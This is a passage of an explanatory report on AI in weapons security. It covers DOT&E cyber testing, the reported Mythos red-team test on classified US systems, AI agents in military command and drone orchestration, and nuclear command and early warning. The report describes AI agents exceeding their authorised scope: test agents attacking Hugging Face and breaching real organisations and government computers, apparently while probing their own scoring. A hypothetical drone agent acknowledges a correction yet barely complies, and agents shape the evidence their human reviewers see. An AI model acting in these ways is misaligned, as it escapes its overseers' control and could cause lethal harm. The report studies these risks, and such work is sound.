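Twelve systems are too few to show that the rise from 30 percent to half is a trend. If each system still had a 30 percent chance of passing, six or more out of 12 would pass about one time in eight by luck. The systems also differ from year to year, and survivability covers physical attacks as well as cyberattacks. DOT&E adds that its cyber testers were barred from some networks and parts of systems, as some of the teams whose work GAO reviewed had been.

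DOT&E's 2022 assessments offer some evidence that "zero trust" helps, even when only partly in place, if well-trained people are defending the network. Under zero trust, a network keeps checking users and devices instead of trusting them because they are already inside. This suits weapons that have to stay connected, because it doesn't depend on keeping every intruder out. However, DOT&E said in the same summary that it had too few people and resources to imitate a hostile state's hackers properly.

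That shortage may have become worse. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) describes a GAO report on staff cuts at DOT&E. After an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in May 2025, the office removed 90 programmes from its oversight list. It removed some for reasons such as cancellation or merger, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The list had 173 entries that May, and DOT&E gives the same total for the end of September, so the published figures don't show how many weapons lost independent oversight. According to Legis1, a site that follows Congress, GAO reported on 30 June 2026 that DOT&E can't carry out the assessments Congress relies on.

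Security testing is now a normal part of building an American weapon, but it was not when many of the weapons still in service were designed. The published results do not make clear whether those weapons have become much harder to break into. Other countries publish less, and there is no obvious reason to think their weapons are more secure.

### The Mythos test on classified systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate banking committee hearing that Mythos, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks (Associated Press, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber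 Command.

If the claim is true as stated, an AI can get past the protection of a government's most secret networks in an afternoon. Some reports were more specific than Warner was. NDTV Profit, citing the Financial Times, wrote that the systems belonged to the NSA, but Warner, as quoted by the Associated Press, said "our", which could mean the NSA's systems or the whole government's.

An unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account later that month. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run a joint test as part of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. According to the official, Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

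Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, describes the test as a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own defences to find weaknesses. The agencies ran Mythos against their own classified environments, and no official has claimed that the test compromised a real system.

The two accounts may be closer than they look. Finding a flaw is not the same as exploiting it, but someone summarising the result for a senator might well call both a break-in. The official also didn't say that Mythos never exploited the flaws, only that finding them within hours did not show it could exploit them as quickly. Neither account is strong evidence. Warner spoke on the record but was passing on what Rudd had told him, while the official may have known more but spoke anonymously. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to Associated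 Press, and Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) reports that the White House and the Pentagon did not immediately respond.

#### What the agencies never disclosed

The published accounts don't name the systems or describe the methods Mythos used. Other missing facts would change what the result means. Nobody has said whether the model worked on live networks or copies, or how serious the flaws were. The testers may have given it passwords, diagrams or source code beforehand, and they may have helped it when it got stuck. It is also unknown whether any of the systems could send orders to conventional or nuclear weapons, since a classified system can be an administrative one, such as an intelligence agency's payroll database.

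#### What it implies for isolated systems

To run Mythos against a classified network, the agencies had to put it inside the network, connect it or give it a copy of the software to study. The test is therefore little evidence of whether an AI on the outside could get in. It is better evidence of what an AI might find once somebody has let it in, and even the official's cautious account of that is worrying. Many flaws may survive in a classified network because few skilled people have ever had the chance to look for them.

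An air gap would stop an AI model on an outside network from sending commands to a weapon. But the model could still find flaws in commercial software that the weapon uses, since anyone can study that software elsewhere. A person would then need to carry the attack across the gap, as with Stuxnet, which would slow the attack down.

The same skill is useful for defence, because engineers can repair the flaws that a test finds. Repairs may take days on an office network, but if a weapon needs months of testing before each change, new flaws could be found faster than engineers can fix them. More than 100 security experts and company leaders told the US government in a letter that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down how unusual Mythos was. If they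 were right, though, attackers may already have similar tools or may get them soon.

### Why several barriers can fail together

Armed forces usually put several barriers in a row, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the next. The barriers give less protection if they can fail for the same reason. The same is true of the two locks in a fuze.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a launcher on a command network has three barriers. A gateway filters the messages that come in, the launcher's computer requires a login, and a separate program checks that each order to fire comes from an authorised post. Each barrier fails in one of every 100 attacks, and the failures are independent. The chance that all three fail in the same attack is then

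1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that the same technician maintains all three barriers with one laptop. In one of every 1,000 attacks, the intruder has already taken over the laptop and can switch everything off. The chance that all three barriers fail is now about

1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000 = 0.001001

This is roughly a thousand times higher than before, and the laptop accounts for 99.9 percent of it. Making the login ten times more reliable would reduce the total only to 0.0010001. Adding a fourth barrier would also barely help if the laptop could switch it off too. But if the laptop couldn't affect the fourth barrier, and that barrier also failed once in 100 attacks, the chance would fall to about one in 100,000.

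Real attacks don't have fixed odds like these. A random fault hits the shared weakness only occasionally, but an intruder who finds it can use it every time. Separately designed barriers may share an operating system, a supplier or an administrator's password, and their designers may not know it. If Mythos really found flaws in almost all the systems it examined, that may be because many of them ran the same software, but the agencies have not said.

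A hard-wired arming switch may make a launcher safer than an extra password or filter would, because an intruder can't close the switch from any computer.

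## AI agents in military command software

An AI agent in command software already has access that an intruder would have to break in to get. The military force that installed it has given it a login, data, and perhaps a way to send orders. Barriers that keep outsiders off the network don't stop the agent, so the danger depends on how other equipment responds to its messages.

### Why the command network reaches further than the missile

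A faulty guidance model can misdirect only the missile that carries it, and people still have to launch each missile. Command software is used earlier, when people are choosing targets and weapons. If an AI agent in that software mistakes a fishing harbour for a naval base, the error can enter the plans of every ship and aircraft assigned to that coast.

The US military is concentrating this work in one product, the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines intelligence and operational data and helps staff find and choose targets. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a September report (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Using one system makes monitoring and repair easier, but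 separate systems would rarely all make the same mistake at once.

Some command software can also give orders to weapons. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes Lattice, a product of the defence company Anduril that connects thousands of sensors and weapons and shows them in one picture. Lattice can recommend an action, such as sending a drone for a closer look, and can pass tasks to the weapons. It uses AI, but Davidovic found no public evidence that a language model runs it.

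An AI agent in military command software may advise a person by giving them information or options. It may also draft an order that a person must approve before any weapon or vehicle receives it, or send an order to the machine without a person approving that particular order. Switching from drafting to sending may take only a setting that removes the approval step.

### What is in use or announced

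#### Language models in targeting

CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reported in March 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was the only large AI system that had run on the Pentagon's classified systems. Its sources thought the US was probably using Claude in its operation against Iran, despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at a Washington think tank, said the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human still in the loop. Montgomery gave this figure as an outsider, and it covers AI in general rather than Claude specifically.

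The Pentagon has not said exactly what the tools do. A CBS analyst said that AI algorithms build files on targets and assign weapons to them. If the analyst is right, some of the software not only gives advice but also drafts part of an order.

More is known about agents in military transport. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) reports an interview with an official of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. Its staff built about 33 AI tools in the first two weeks of the Iran operation, and about half are still in use. The staff worked inside Maven, using a Palantir product that coordinates AI agents. One tool summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five people hours. Nobody has independently confirmed these numbers. The tools the official described only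 advise, so a mistake could send fuel to the wrong airfield but could not fire a weapon.

#### The Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched a project to use AI agents in targeting. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the U.S. Department of War (the name the Defense Department now uses), describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building the network with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action and that early uses include predictive targeting.

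As described, the agents advise, and the department says they do not select or strike targets by themselves. But its AI office says the project's scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (U.S. Department of War). The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. An agent could help with the last steps by writing an order for a commander to sign, or by sending one. It is unclear from the published material which of these the department might later allow.

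#### The orchestrator prize

An orchestrator is software that turns one person's instruction into separate orders for a group of vehicles. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, offered up to $100 million for prototypes (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). It wants the software to turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution".

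Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes a sample command, taken from the contest's guidance, that tells vehicles to hold position and save battery unless a threat crosses a certain line. The software has to keep working when jamming interrupts its link to the operator, and it has to show how good the link is so that the operator doesn't mistakenly believe they control vehicles that can't receive orders. The published descriptions don't say whether a person must approve each translated order. Because one operator would direct many vehicles over unreliable links, the software will probably have to send many orders by itself.

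OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has a limited part in the contest. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), unnamed sources said that its open-source model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would not be involved in targeting authority or weapons integration. But a diagram in one bid places the model between the human operator and the machines, where a translation error could change an order. If a commander says "strike the truck once the bus has left" and the model drops the condition, the drones receive a clear, valid order that she never gave.

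The programme was still running in November 2026, when Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported the department's latest announcement. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* says that evaluators are testing the entries live and that the department will publish results after the contest. Until then, there are no public figures on how often an entry misinterprets an order. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* says that true swarming, in which drones share information and adapt to losses without central control, remains largely unproven in combat.

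It can be hard to tell from outside whether a person or an AI chose a target. In a January 2026 video of a Pentagon experiment, one drone led three others that struck three simulated tanks within seconds of one another. The narrator said the leader drone would identify what to hit, but Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the AI.

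#### Fury

The American company Scout AI has demonstrated a system called Fury, in which an agent gave orders that ended in an explosion. A commander stated a goal, and the software wrote a plan and submitted it for approval. After the commander approved it, Fury gave each vehicle its task in ordinary language and adjusted the plan as the situation changed, according to Scout AI.

TechSpot reports that a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated it to models of about 10 billion parameters on a ground vehicle and several drones. The smaller models commanded the software that drove the vehicle and flew the drones. The ground vehicle went to its position and released the drones, and one of them detonated a charge on an unarmed test truck. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* also reports that the system worked from simple verbal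 orders.

Fury drafts a plan and then sends orders. The commander approved the initial plan, and the company's account mentions no further approval for changes. A detour around a fallen tree hardly needs new approval, but a switch to a second truck does. The demonstration is good evidence that someone can connect a language model to an explosive charge through a chain of other software, but weak evidence of reliability, because the company chose what to film and didn't publish the number of failed attempts.

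| System | Stage in late 2026 | What the AI does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models in targeting | In use | Advises; may draft the choice of weapon | Whether to strike |
| Agent Network | Launched in June | Advises | Every targeting decision, according to the Pentagon |
| Orchestrator prize entries | Prototypes in testing | Translate an instruction and probably send the orders | The instruction, and possibly each order |
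| Fury | Company demonstration | Drafts a plan, then sends and changes orders | The goal and the initial plan |

### From an agent's mistake to a weapon

The argument that networked agents could fire weapons without an order has four premises:

1. Armed forces place agents in command software.
2. This software can send orders that weapons accept.
3. Agents sometimes act beyond the scope that people authorised.
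4. The remaining checks can fail.

All four conditions have to be true of the same system, but the evidence so far comes from separate cases. Agents give advice in Maven, a company's demonstration included orders to weapons, and commercial models acted beyond their authorised scope in tests.

#### Are agents really there?

A sceptic can say that "agent" is a fashionable name for a search tool and that armed forces will drop agents when they see how unreliable they are. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites a mathematical argument for their unreliability from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word). Some tasks need more computation than that, and Sikka argues that the model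 can't avoid making things up on those tasks.

This limit applies to the language model by itself. An agent can hand a hard calculation to an ordinary program, although it still has to choose the right program and understand the answer. An organisation can also install an agent that isn't good enough for its job. The premise is true for agents that advise, given Transportation Command's tools and the Agent Network. For agents that send orders to armed vehicles, the public evidence consists of demonstrations and contest entries.

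#### Would a weapon obey?

Most software at a headquarters cannot fire weapons. If an agent puts a bridge on a target list, a planner still has to assign an aircraft, and a pilot has to turn on the master arm switch and press the release button, neither of which the agent can operate.

The objection is much weaker for drones that take orders from an orchestrator, because the buyer wants them to act on the software's messages. Authentication doesn't block an order from an agent inside the command software, because the order does come from that software, and a safe-and-arm device doesn't check who chose the target. The premise is true of systems like Fury and doubtful for a missile on a crewed fighter. For launchers whose computers can fire without a crew, such as a Patriot battery's, the answer depends on whether anyone connects an agent to that computer. No source reports that anyone has.

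#### Do agents exceed their scope?

The strongest evidence comes from 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, although the testers had meant to keep the agents apart. Later in August, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that agents also broke into Australian government computers without being told to attack anything.

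The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8 percent. This figure applies to the models and tasks that the institute tested, so it can't be used to predict how often a targeting agent would take such actions.

None of these agents is reported to have reached a weapon. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking skill, where agents are more likely to attack computers than when they are sorting satellite pictures. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. That is quite different from trying to control missiles, but it could still be dangerous if an agent's score depended on the number of targets it found.

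Another objection is that the incidents happened in companies' tests, while armed forces restrict their agents more tightly. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads US Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that none of his command's agents "have strayed to this point" (The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*). The agents have been in development only since April, and he said that they are "only allowed to do so much". He didn't say how many tasks they had completed. An agent that strays on average once in 100 tasks has a better than one-in-three chance of completing 100 without straying, so a few months without an incident may be only weak evidence that the agents are reliable.

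Laboratory experiments support the premise less firmly than the 2026 breaches do, because none of the studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed showed convincingly that its result would hold outside the laboratory. The breaches affected real organisations, but they don't show how an agent would behave with a commander's instructions and a launcher's controls, and nobody has published a test of that.

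#### Can the remaining checks fail?

The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. A person who approves each strike can stop an agent's mistake if she has a way to notice it.

A reviewer's approval of a strike isn't an independent check if the AI agent that proposed the strike also wrote the evidence for it. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent proposes 100 strikes and five are wrong. A reviewer who examines the original footage catches four of the five, so one wrong strike goes ahead. If she sees only the agent's summaries, and the summaries for four of the wrong strikes repeat the error in the proposal, she can catch only the fifth, so about four wrong strikes go ahead.

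The number of targets makes this worse. At Montgomery's figure of a thousand potential targets a day, reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A large military can easily find 21 people, but it may be harder to allow them ten minutes per target when the software is meant to produce options within seconds.

Supervisors also have to know which agents are running. A Pentagon intelligence security official told Washington Technology that people in the department can build their own agents. The official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official did not work on the Agent Network, so these comments are about the wider department.

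In some projects the buyer wants less human supervision. Help Net Security describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a US Army programme for agents that would attack enemy computer networks and report back as little as possible. According to the project page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight". It isn't known whether a working version exists, and the programme doesn't involve firing missiles. But it shows that commanders may deliberately give up supervision when secrecy or speed matters more to them.

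A hard-wired arming switch would stop even an agent as skilled at finding software flaws as Mythos, unless the armed force had left it out to save time or weight.

### Whose judgment explains a strike

Davidovic asks how much of a decision is still a person's once an AI agent has prepared it. She identifies four features that make agents built on language models useful in command software. The agents take the initiative, for instance by sending a drone for another look without asking. They interpret unstructured material, such as radio transcripts and patrol reports. They break a goal into smaller goals and reorder them when conditions change, and they remember earlier events and use them in later decisions.

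AI agents in military command software take over work that people used to do. Older software asked for human input at points its designers had set, but an agent may decide whether its evidence is good enough to continue without asking. For example, if the agent has stored a record that tree shade once changed the apparent colour of a certain vehicle, it might accept a less certain match the next time, and the commander may not know that the standard has changed.

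Davidovic holds that human judgment must at least form part of the explanation of why a strike happened. How data are chosen and interpreted largely determines which target a force hits. If an AI agent chooses and interprets the data, she argues, the person who signs the order contributes little to the explanation, even though the strike could not have happened without that signature.

In her analogy, a police officer tells a prosecutor that the suspect owned the right kind of gun and was seen nearby, but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor files the charge. People would explain the mistake by pointing to what the officer left out.

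Davidovic answers several objections. People test an agent before it is used, but once it has revised its goals and drawn on its memory, their earlier judgment may be too remote to explain what it did. People could also watch it in real time, but she thinks there would be too much to follow without a second AI to interpret the first. And although a person may make the final choice of target, that person would be reasoning from a selection the agent made.

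The argument's weak point is that commanders have always relied on selections made by others. An intelligence officer also leaves things out, and nobody concludes that the commander's judgment is empty. Davidovic can reply that with a human staff, some person's judgment still explains the strike. That difference matters for holding someone responsible, but for protecting civilians it matters more whether the agent selects better or worse than the officer, which the paper does not measure. The argument is also weaker where a reviewer has the access and time to check the original video for each target.

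### Six ways to lose hold of an agent

A commander who can still cancel a wrong order has not lost control in the strict sense. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, is largely about how that power to correct an agent could weaken. The paper derives six failures from what agents can do:

- Interpretive divergence: the agent understands an instruction differently from the person who gave it. Told to "secure" a bridge, it might treat every approaching car as hostile.
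- Correction absorption: the agent accepts a correction but fits it into its existing plan, so that its behaviour hardly changes.
- Belief resistance: the agent has gathered so much evidence for its own view that an operator's contrary judgment carries too little weight.
- Commitment irreversibility: many small steps, each of them permitted, add up to something that nobody can undo. Moving a drone, revealing its position and warning nearby units could together start a fight.
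- State divergence: after hours of independent work, the agent's situation no longer matches the operator's picture of it, and her corrections stop making sense.
- Cascade severance: one agent behaves oddly, the others treat it as a threat and become harder to correct, and their own behaviour then alarms the rest.

Sahoo says that four of the six, all but commitment irreversibility and state divergence, have no counterpart in traditional automation. Human subordinates do have versions of most of them. An officer can misread an order, or agree to it and carry on much as before. Armed forces have dealt with this through training, questioning and punishment, but it's unclear how much of that would work on software.

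The paper's remedy is a score for how much control people have, updated throughout a mission. Six measures, one for each failure, run from 0 to 1, and the score is the lowest of them:

control score = min(n₁, n₂, n₃, n₄, n₅, n₆)

Below 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they stop acting autonomously and enter a preset safe state. A separate system enforces these limits, so an agent can't avoid them by arguing against them.

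Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones' agents conclude that a valuable target is nearby. The score falls from 0.92 to 0.64. The commander tells the agents to ignore the target. Two comply, but the third acknowledges the order and moves only 40 percent of its sensor time elsewhere. The six measures are now 0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80 and 1.0. Their average is 0.78, but the system restricts the drones because the lowest is 0.58. The commander then resets the third agent's beliefs about the target, and after 45 minutes the score is back at 0.86.

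That recovery doesn't fit the paper's formula. The fourth measure shows how much of a fixed budget for irreversible actions remains, and agents can only reduce that budget. The measure stood at 0.71 after 28 minutes, so the score could not have risen above that level unless somebody enlarged the budget, which the scenario doesn't mention.

Measurement is a more serious difficulty. Scoring interpretive divergence requires knowing what the operator meant and how far the agent's understanding differs from it. Testers can check this beforehand with sample orders, but the order that causes trouble in battle is likely to be one that nobody thought to include. The six failures are a useful list of things to test for, but neither the list nor the scenario is evidence of how often they happen.

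### A ban or supervised use

Davidovic cites Cummings's 2025 conference paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, which proposes the ban described in its title. Generative AI includes the language models on which current agents run. Cummings's 2026 reasons for thinking such systems unsuitable for weapons support a ban: the systems can behave differently in the same situation, lack reliable reasoning and spatial awareness, and can't dependably check their own work.

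In that article, she prefers strict testing to an outright ban. She may have changed her mind, but a government could adopt both positions by keeping generative AI away from weapon controls and allowing other AI in weapons after strict testing.

What a ban covered would depend on how it defined "weapon control". It would clearly cover a language model that orders a drone to detonate, and it should cover one that translates a commander's words into orders for armed drones. It might not cover an agent that only ranks targets, which Davidovic sees as much of the problem. Covering such agents would make the ban hard to enforce, because an inspector could not tell by examining a launcher whether a language model had helped write the target list.

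Davidovic rejects a ban on agents in data analysis and battle management as unrealistic, because armed forces and companies already use them. This argument isn't decisive, since states have banned chemical weapons even though many of the ingredients have civilian uses. Instead of a ban, she would test agents in realistic conditions, keep some rules in code that no language model interprets, and limit how far human judgment may be from the outcome. She also warns against relying on a human signature where it no longer affects the decision.

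One argument for using agents under supervision is that modern forces collect more video and intercepted messages than their analysts can review, and a missed report can also kill people. Tadross and Jonker (2026) argue in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* that American war plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They work for Scale AI, which sells agents to the military, so they have a conflict of interest. Agents might also catch human mistakes. NDTV reports that some targeting experts hope automated checks against public maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. Such a check might show that a building on a target list is now a school.

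Army Cyber Command is introducing AI agents gradually. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command's staff check the agents' work daily, retrain them when needed and decide task by task what an agent may do alone. For now, a human remains in the loop for all of the work. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said opponents will use the technology regardless of what rules the United States adopts.

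Supervision of this kind works best when a result is much easier to check than to produce and when mistakes can be repaired. If an agent flags a suspicious login, an analyst can read the record in a few minutes and restore the account if the agent was wrong. To check a proposed target properly, an analyst may have to repeat most of the agent's work, and nobody can reverse a strike. The agents' success in network defence is therefore a poor reason to let them send orders to weapons.

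## Nuclear weapons

A nuclear missile's guidance steers it to its target, its locks keep people from using it without permission, and a command system warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to the crews. Governments keep much of this secret, especially anything involving AI. What they have published suggests that AI plays little part in guiding most nuclear missiles and has no known part in the locks. It may already have a part in the command system.

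### Guidance

The American Minuteman III, which stands in an underground silo, steers by inertial navigation, as the V-2 did. Its crew selects a stored target before launch. The engines burn for a few minutes, and the warhead then coasts through space and falls along a path already set by its speed and direction. The missile has no seeker, so a recognition network would have nothing to analyze. It also has no data link in flight, so nobody can call it back.

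Software is more useful in nuclear cruise missiles because they fly close to the ground for hours. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) suggests that AI could help planners find the best flight paths for cruise missiles before a war.

Some newer weapons would have to steer themselves for much longer. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, write that Russia and China have announced autonomous delivery systems that are or could be nuclear-armed, although these may be only semi-autonomous. The best-known Russian example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean. A software fault could send its nuclear warhead to the wrong coast, and Russia has published almost nothing about how the software works. Hruby and Miller want a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until engineers understand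 the technology better.

### Locks and codes

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, at first to weapons stationed in Europe, where it worried that allied soldiers or a rogue officer might seize one. On later versions, entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon.

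Other parts protect against accidents. A "strong link" blocks the electrical path to the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals, and a "weak link" fails early in a fire, so the weapon can't detonate. Many warheads also have sensors that must detect the conditions of flight before the warhead can arm, much like an ordinary missile's fuze.

A Minuteman launch also needs people. Two officers in an underground launch centre compare the codes in an order with codes from a safe. The order also contains the code to unlock the missiles, and the officers don't have that code until the order arrives. They turn their keys together, and a second crew in another centre normally has to do the same. An AI that had taken over one centre's computer would still need the unlocking code and, normally, the second crew.

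Coded locks on nuclear weapons are effective only if people manage the codes properly. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer, claimed that the US Air Force had set the unlocking code to eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force denied it. Britain relies on its submarine crews, rather than a code from shore, to prevent an unauthorized launch. Little is publicly known about the locks of several other states.

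No government has said that it uses AI in the locks on its nuclear weapons. The locks' designs are secret, so this is only weak evidence that they contain no AI, but there is no obvious use for a trained model in a device that checks a code. Lin thinks AI could strengthen human control in some settings, including control over access to the weapons.

### Warning and orders

In the United States, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch and trigger an alert at a command centre in Colorado. According to Hruby and Miller, analysts there then check whether ground radars confirm the launch, validate the calculated path and expected target, and either pass the warning to military and political leaders or stop it. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

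Software acts earlier in the Russian arrangement. The detection system automatically warns the leadership, while an operator reports separately and can argue that the warning is an error and should go no further.

According to Lin, in every known case a national leader's orders travel down a human chain of command, and no leader has a button that ignites a missile's engines.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and says that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Hruby and Miller thought in 2021 that the American command centre might already be using AI to build its combined picture of incoming threats. In 2020 its commander, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, told Congress that for missile detection he preferred having people supervise the machine to having them approve each step, because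 machines are faster. Lin says that, beyond such hints, nobody has made public how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command.

### How isolated the command system is

American officials have defended old equipment on security grounds. In 2014 an Air Force general told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the age of the missile control systems, which still used eight-inch floppy disks, helped protect them from hackers. The Air Force replaced the disks in 2019. The officer whose unit maintained the system said nobody could hack something without an internet address.

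This is partly right, since an intruder can't reach such a computer from an ordinary office and few hackers have ever seen one. But there are possible ways in besides the internet. Minuteman silos have buried cables and radio receivers, and technicians bring equipment to them. Blair wrote that a Pentagon review in the 1990s had found an electronic back door into a naval radio network that sends launch orders to submarines, and that the Navy changed its procedures as a result. The *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, states that "Nuclear weapons can be hacked" because all digital systems are at risk. That argument is more convincing for interference than for an unauthorised launch, for which an intruder would also have to get past the codes and the crews.

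#### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based missiles, for most of an hour. The Air Force traced the fault to a circuit card that had come loose in a launch centre's computer. The computer then sent signals at the wrong times and disrupted the network it shared with the other centres.

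Investigators found no sign of an attack. Officials said the president could still have launched the missiles, because a command aircraft can send them orders by radio. But Blair pointed out that while the crews were out of contact, they could not have seen or cancelled an attempt by someone else to launch the missiles.

The episode is good evidence that one small part can bring down an entire closed network. It does little to show that someone could take control of the missiles, because the fault cut the crews off from them without giving anyone else a code.

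#### What modernisation changes

The American nuclear command system is more than 30 years old and consists of over 200 separate systems, according to Hruby and Miller. The United States is replacing much of it, and the Minuteman missile is due to be succeeded by a new one, the Sentinel. The new equipment will rely on far more software, which needs updates and involves suppliers. Planners also want nuclear and conventional command to share information, which could open paths between previously unconnected networks.

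Newer equipment has advantages too. Engineers can build in better encryption and constant monitoring, and they no longer have to find spare parts for a 1970s computer. Hruby and Miller expect AI to help detect intruders and reroute messages around damaged links. They add that an AI security tool is also a new target, because an attacker can tamper with its data or algorithms. Outsiders can't judge from the public record whether the new system will be safer.

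### Misleading a leader or seizing a launcher

An AI would need access to a closed network, an unlocking code that the launch centre doesn't hold, and a way to replace two crews to seize a Minuteman launcher. It could also cause a launch by influencing the US president's decision, which would only require it to be part of the system that informs the president and to make an error at a bad moment. If the president believed a false warning and ordered an attack, the codes would be genuine and the locks would open as designed. The president needs nobody else's consent to give the order.

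Influence is therefore the more likely route, and it doesn't require an AI with its own aims. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellite and radar data and ends with a confident recommendation to the leader. The leader still decides, but has only the information the AI supplies, and people tend to trust such systems too much. The AI may even be outside nuclear command. In another of Lin's examples, a country lets an AI attack an enemy's satellites in a conventional war. The enemy could see this as a strategic threat, especially if the satellites also supported its nuclear forces.

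Even if AI made a mistaken nuclear launch more likely, it could still be unlikely. A false warning would have to survive a comparison of satellite and radar data, and a leader would have to act on it. People have rejected every known false alarm so far, but there have been few serious ones, so this record can't rule out a rare failure.

#### The alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings.

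Petrov didn't know that. He reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later said he had been only about half sure. His report stopped the warning early, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with the United States were very bad. But he could not launch anything, and other people would have had to believe the warning after him, so some accounts go too far in crediting him with preventing a nuclear war.

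A calculation with invented numbers shows why his doubts were reasonable. If a system gives one false alarm every ten years, and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, there are 100 false alarms for each real attack. Any single alarm has about a 1 percent chance of being real, however much the signal looks like a missile. The chance is higher in a crisis, when leaders also have the least patience for doubt.

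Lin cites an American case from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live warning computer. He argues that an AI responsible for combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have taken this for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as an attack. His conclusion depends on which data the AI receives. In 1979 officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned that they had detected nothing. An AI could have discovered this too if it had its own connections to those stations, but not if it received only the computer's combined picture.

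### Wargames with language models

Researchers have tried to find out what advice language models would give in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides simultaneously chose an announced intention and an action from a list ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

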